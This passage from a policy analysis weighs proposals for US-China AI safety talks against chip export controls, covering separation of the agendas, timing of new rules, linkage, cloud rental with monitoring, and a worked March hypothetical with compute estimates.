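Beijing may also not want what Mallaby would offer. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, writes that Chinese authorities do not want American chips in their AI systems, because Washington could exploit the dependence at any time, and that they would rather use weaker chips for a while. If he is right, Beijing would agree to very little on safety in exchange for permission to buy more H200s. It would probably offer more for chipmaking machines, which would help it do without American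 chips altogether. But Washington could hardly reverse that concession once Chinese manufacturers had the machines and had learned to run them.

A commentary from Chatham House, a London think tank, criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. It argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because smugglers evade the rules and developers keep finding ways to do more with less hardware. The commentary is about competition with China and has little to do with bargaining over safety, but its argument poses a problem for Mallaby. If the controls matter less each year, an offer to lift them also loses value, and Washington should trade soon or not at all. McGuire expects the shortage to hurt China more as training runs grow, which would be a reason to wait.

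### Keeping chips off the agenda

In a July 2026 Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander propose keeping export controls and Chinese access to American models out of safety talks. They also would not press China to stop publishing its own models. Officials would compare how they test for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and unreliable models that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. The two governments would not trade concessions in these talks, but they could bargain over chips separately.

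People who disagree completely about chip controls can support keeping them out of safety talks. McGuire wants much tighter controls and a safety dialogue that does not cover them. MacCarthy, who calls the controls "a policy of the past," also thinks the dialogue should leave them out.

MacCarthy and Schonander borrow part of the idea from Sheehan, who calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each country does what it thinks its own security requires, whatever the other does, and they meet to learn from each other. Sheehan accepts that some safety techniques also make models more capable and suggests weighing the two effects. For example, if a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but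 not reveal the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge that goes into models.

Sheehan considers trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary". American officials can't take their counterparts' word that they are testing for some danger, but he thinks a long technical discussion usually reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about it. Only someone who has run a biological test, rather than just read the policy document, can explain which questions turned out to be too easy. Such discussions therefore give Americans grounds for confidence in Chinese competence even if they don't trust Chinese intentions.

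Xiao partly accepts separating chip controls from safety talks. The subtitle of her September article recommends that practical cooperation "exist alongside competition", and she does not ask to put chips on the agenda. But she also thinks that official progress depends on a political environment that "enables, rather than constrains, technical cooperation". Chip controls can affect that environment even when they are off the agenda. For example, a Chinese ministry angered by a new rule can send its specialists to the talks with orders to say nothing of substance.

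MacCarthy and Schonander also mention a minimum level of trust, but only as a requirement for later steps, such as agreeing on red lines or limits on releasing models. They expect regular technical exchanges to build it, whereas Xiao thinks the exchanges can't achieve much without some trust beforehand. MacCarthy and Schonander seem to be right about simple arrangements, because the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 while the chip controls were still in force. Xiao's condition is more plausible for tests of unreleased models, where each side would be handing over something the other could misuse.

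Chinese participants may be unwilling to leave chips out of safety talks. An American who met party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists before the May summit described the conversations in Townhall (2026). His hosts always complained first about export controls, then about limits on remote computing, and then about the Entity List. After that, they asked to move from competition to managing risk. He took this as proof that Trump's pressure was working. It also suggests that the two sides can still discuss safety separately if the Americans allow time for the complaints at the start.

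*America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* (2026) gives a less encouraging account of Geneva. People familiar with the talks say in the article that the Chinese officials refused to discuss safety at all until Washington lifted the chip controls. The sources are anonymous and their account goes further than Singer's, but if Beijing took that position again, safety talks could not be held separately from talks on chips. The article also reports that some people in China suspect requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain technical secrets, a fear that removing chips from the agenda would not address.

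So far the US and Chinese governments have attached the AI dialogue to their trade talks instead of keeping the two separate. To separate them, the specialists would probably need their own meetings, attended by senior officials who can authorise them to talk. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to include both specialists and senior officials, because experts without authority can't commit anyone to a follow-up.

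### No new restrictions just before a meeting

Xiao asks Washington for less than Mallaby does, and her proposal would allow existing controls to stay. She proposes that governments avoid "additional rounds of sanctions or technology restrictions immediately preceding a dialogue" and stop describing every advance in AI as a move in a contest.

Most of her other recommendations are meant to keep people in touch. Agencies would first designate contact points for AI emergencies, which they might develop into a fuller crisis system. Researchers would meet online or in third countries. She also suggests voluntary "negative lists" of cyber operations that neither country would carry out with AI, and an agreement on which kinds of critical infrastructure deserve protection. She bases these proposals partly on what she calls an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most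 of the knowledge about frontier AI while governments have the authority to manage a crisis.

Contact points and foreign venues require very little of Washington and no change in chip policy, but they could still fail through neglect. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the new incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A Chinese official reporting a runaway model needs to know which American will answer and whether that person can reach someone more senior at any hour.

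Holding back new restrictions is harder, and Xiao does not define "immediately" before a dialogue. If Washington held three dialogues a year and issued no rules in the four weeks before each, it would be unable to issue rules for 12 weeks of the year. But Xiao also wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly. If that group met monthly and the same pause applied, Washington would have almost no time to issue new rules, and Beijing would have a reason to ask for more meetings even if it had nothing to discuss. A short, fixed pause before only the main dialogue would avoid this.

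Both sides would presumably have to show this restraint. China proposed its own export controls on AI technology a few weeks before the next exchange was due, and an American negotiator could reasonably complain about that too.

The proposal assumes that the date of a rule matters as well as its content. This is plausible for a summit, where a leader does not want to look weak in public. It is less obvious for a technical meeting, because a Chinese company loses the same computing power whether the rule comes before or after the talks. A rule issued the day after a friendly meeting may even look like deceit and spoil the next one. Washington may also issue many more rules. Tao (2026) reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed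 that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. If officials keep adding restrictions, they will struggle to schedule them away from meetings.

### Renting out computing power instead of selling chips

Silicon Ranch proposes ending all sales of advanced chips to China but giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous work. Chinese developers could then train models on American chips without possessing them.

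McGuire explained the attraction of this arrangement on Mallaby's podcast. If Washington allows chip sales and later changes its mind, the buyers keep the chips they have, so the reversal takes years to have its full effect, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at once. But McGuire does not favour the idea today. He considers Chinese use of the cloud a large loophole, and in November he called for strong rules against renting out chips that Chinese companies may not buy.

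Monitoring would work better for detecting large training runs than for detecting attempts to remove a model's safeguards. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the size at which China's own draft controls would begin to apply, takes about 2.9 million chip-days if each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second. That is 30,000 chips for a little over three months, and a provider would notice an order of that size without reading any of the customer's data. But retraining a downloaded model to remove its safeguards needs only a tiny fraction of that computing power, and the job would look like thousands of others. To recognise it, the provider would have to inspect the work itself, which few companies in any country would accept.

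Customers can also hide who controls their accounts. When McGuire described pressing a button to shut off Chinese users, Mallaby asked how a provider could do so without knowing which accounts were Chinese. Providers would need to check who ultimately controls each customer. Chatham House proposes a similar check as one of several layers of control, along with thresholds for training compute and limits on the queries people can send to powerful models. It warns that allies need shared rules for these layers, since a single permissive country would leave a gap.

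The US could switch off computing that it rents to China, which appeals to Washington but not to Beijing. Chinese officials who distrust US chips in their own data centres are unlikely to prefer renting chips in the US. Silicon Ranch concedes that China would probably find the offer condescending. Chinese companies might accept it anyway, since ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly trained leading models on restricted chips in South-East Asia.

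Broad access would also give up much of the time the controls are supposed to gain. Because models like Mythos exist, the US government would have to forbid some training runs on the rented machines, which would mean American officials deciding what Chinese companies may build. The Chinese government might find that harder to accept than a refusal to sell chips.

American policy has moved away from substitution but has not quite ended it. The November 2026 rule requires data centres worldwide to get a licence before they provide large volumes of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). But Chinese companies can still rent capacity inside the United States (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026). Washington can supervise data centres there most easily, so a version of Silicon Ranch's plan remains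 possible if both governments want it.

### Relying less on controls

Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser doubt that any arrangement built on denying access will last. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), they argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and may have pushed China to build cheaper, open models and give them away. Their main evidence is from June 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two best models. The next day, Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and advertised that no border could cut users off from it.

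They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Chinese open models handled under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. These figures are good evidence that Chinese models are popular with customers who compare prices, but little evidence that they are as capable as the best American ones. Even a narrowing gap in capability would not show that the gap would have been as narrow without the controls.

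Graylin and Rosenwasser propose keeping American models open to the world, regulating them at home, cooperating with China where both countries have something at stake, and building a social safety net before AI displaces workers. The United States could do most of this without an agreement with Beijing. They answer the usual objection, that regulation would let China win the AI race, by pointing out that China already regulates AI. Companies there had filed more than 700 generative models with the authorities by the end of 2025, each after a security assessment. Beijing also discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200 chip, which they take as a sign that China is not trying to win regardless of the consequences.

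The safety value of the plan depends almost entirely on the regulation. If American testers miss a dangerous ability, open access would make it available to everyone at once. The writers admit that a Mythos-class model could give a hostile user real advantages if its guardrails failed. Their criticism also weakens the case for linking chip controls to safety talks, since Beijing has little reason to make concessions over controls it expects to get around.

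### A chip rule two weeks before a dialogue

In November 2026 Washington issued its remote-access rule days before a summit and with safety talks expected. China's foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to "the consensus reached between the two sides" and promised "necessary measures". Stan warned that the rule could strain an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of an export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November. Chip controls were therefore already linked to minerals rather than to safety talks.

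In a hypothetical case with slightly more time, the Commerce Department plans to publish a rule on 1 March that will stop Chinese companies from renting 20,000 advanced chips in Asian data centres. On 15 March, specialists from the US and Chinese governments are due to compare their tests of whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon.

*Separation* advises Washington to publish the rule on 1 March and refuse to discuss it at the safety talks on 15 March. This would close the loophole on time, but Beijing might cancel the talks or send people who discuss only chips, and the specialists would then learn nothing about each other's tests. Washington could reduce that risk by telling the Chinese side about the rule beforehand and offering a separate meeting on it, though the warning would also give the companies time to use the chips more heavily.

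Under *timing*, Washington waits until after the 15th. In those two weeks the companies get another 280,000 chip-days (20,000 × 14), about a tenth of the 10²⁶ training run described above. That seems little to concede for a better chance of a useful meeting. If the companies were renting 200,000 chips, the extra chip-days would cover almost the whole run, and waiting would be much harder to defend. Washington would also have to consider how the rule will look on 16 March, and could perhaps announce well in advance that it is coming.

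*Linkage* would have Washington offer to soften or drop the rule if China agrees, for example, to test its open models for biological dangers before release. Nobody could negotiate and verify that in two weeks, so the rule would have to wait for months. At 20,000 chips, a five-month delay is equivalent to slightly more than one full training run. If the offer succeeds, it would also give American officials a reason to draft harsh rules to trade away, and Chinese officials a reason to hold back on safety until the next rule appears.

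*Substitution* would change the rule so that Washington still closes the unsupervised data centres but lets the same companies rent chips where a provider checks their identity and the size of their training runs. Chinese developers would keep their computing power, so the rule would gain little time, and Beijing might object to the supervision as much as to a ban. Writing workable checks could also take longer than two weeks.

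Graylin and Rosenwasser would presumably advise dropping the rule and putting the effort into the tests instead. This would lose whatever time the rule would have gained, but they think that is not much.

Washington could follow several of these recommendations at once by delaying the rule until 16 March, keeping it off the agenda and exempting supervised data centres. But it could not also offer the rule as part of a bargain, because the specialists would then spend 15 March discussing chips.
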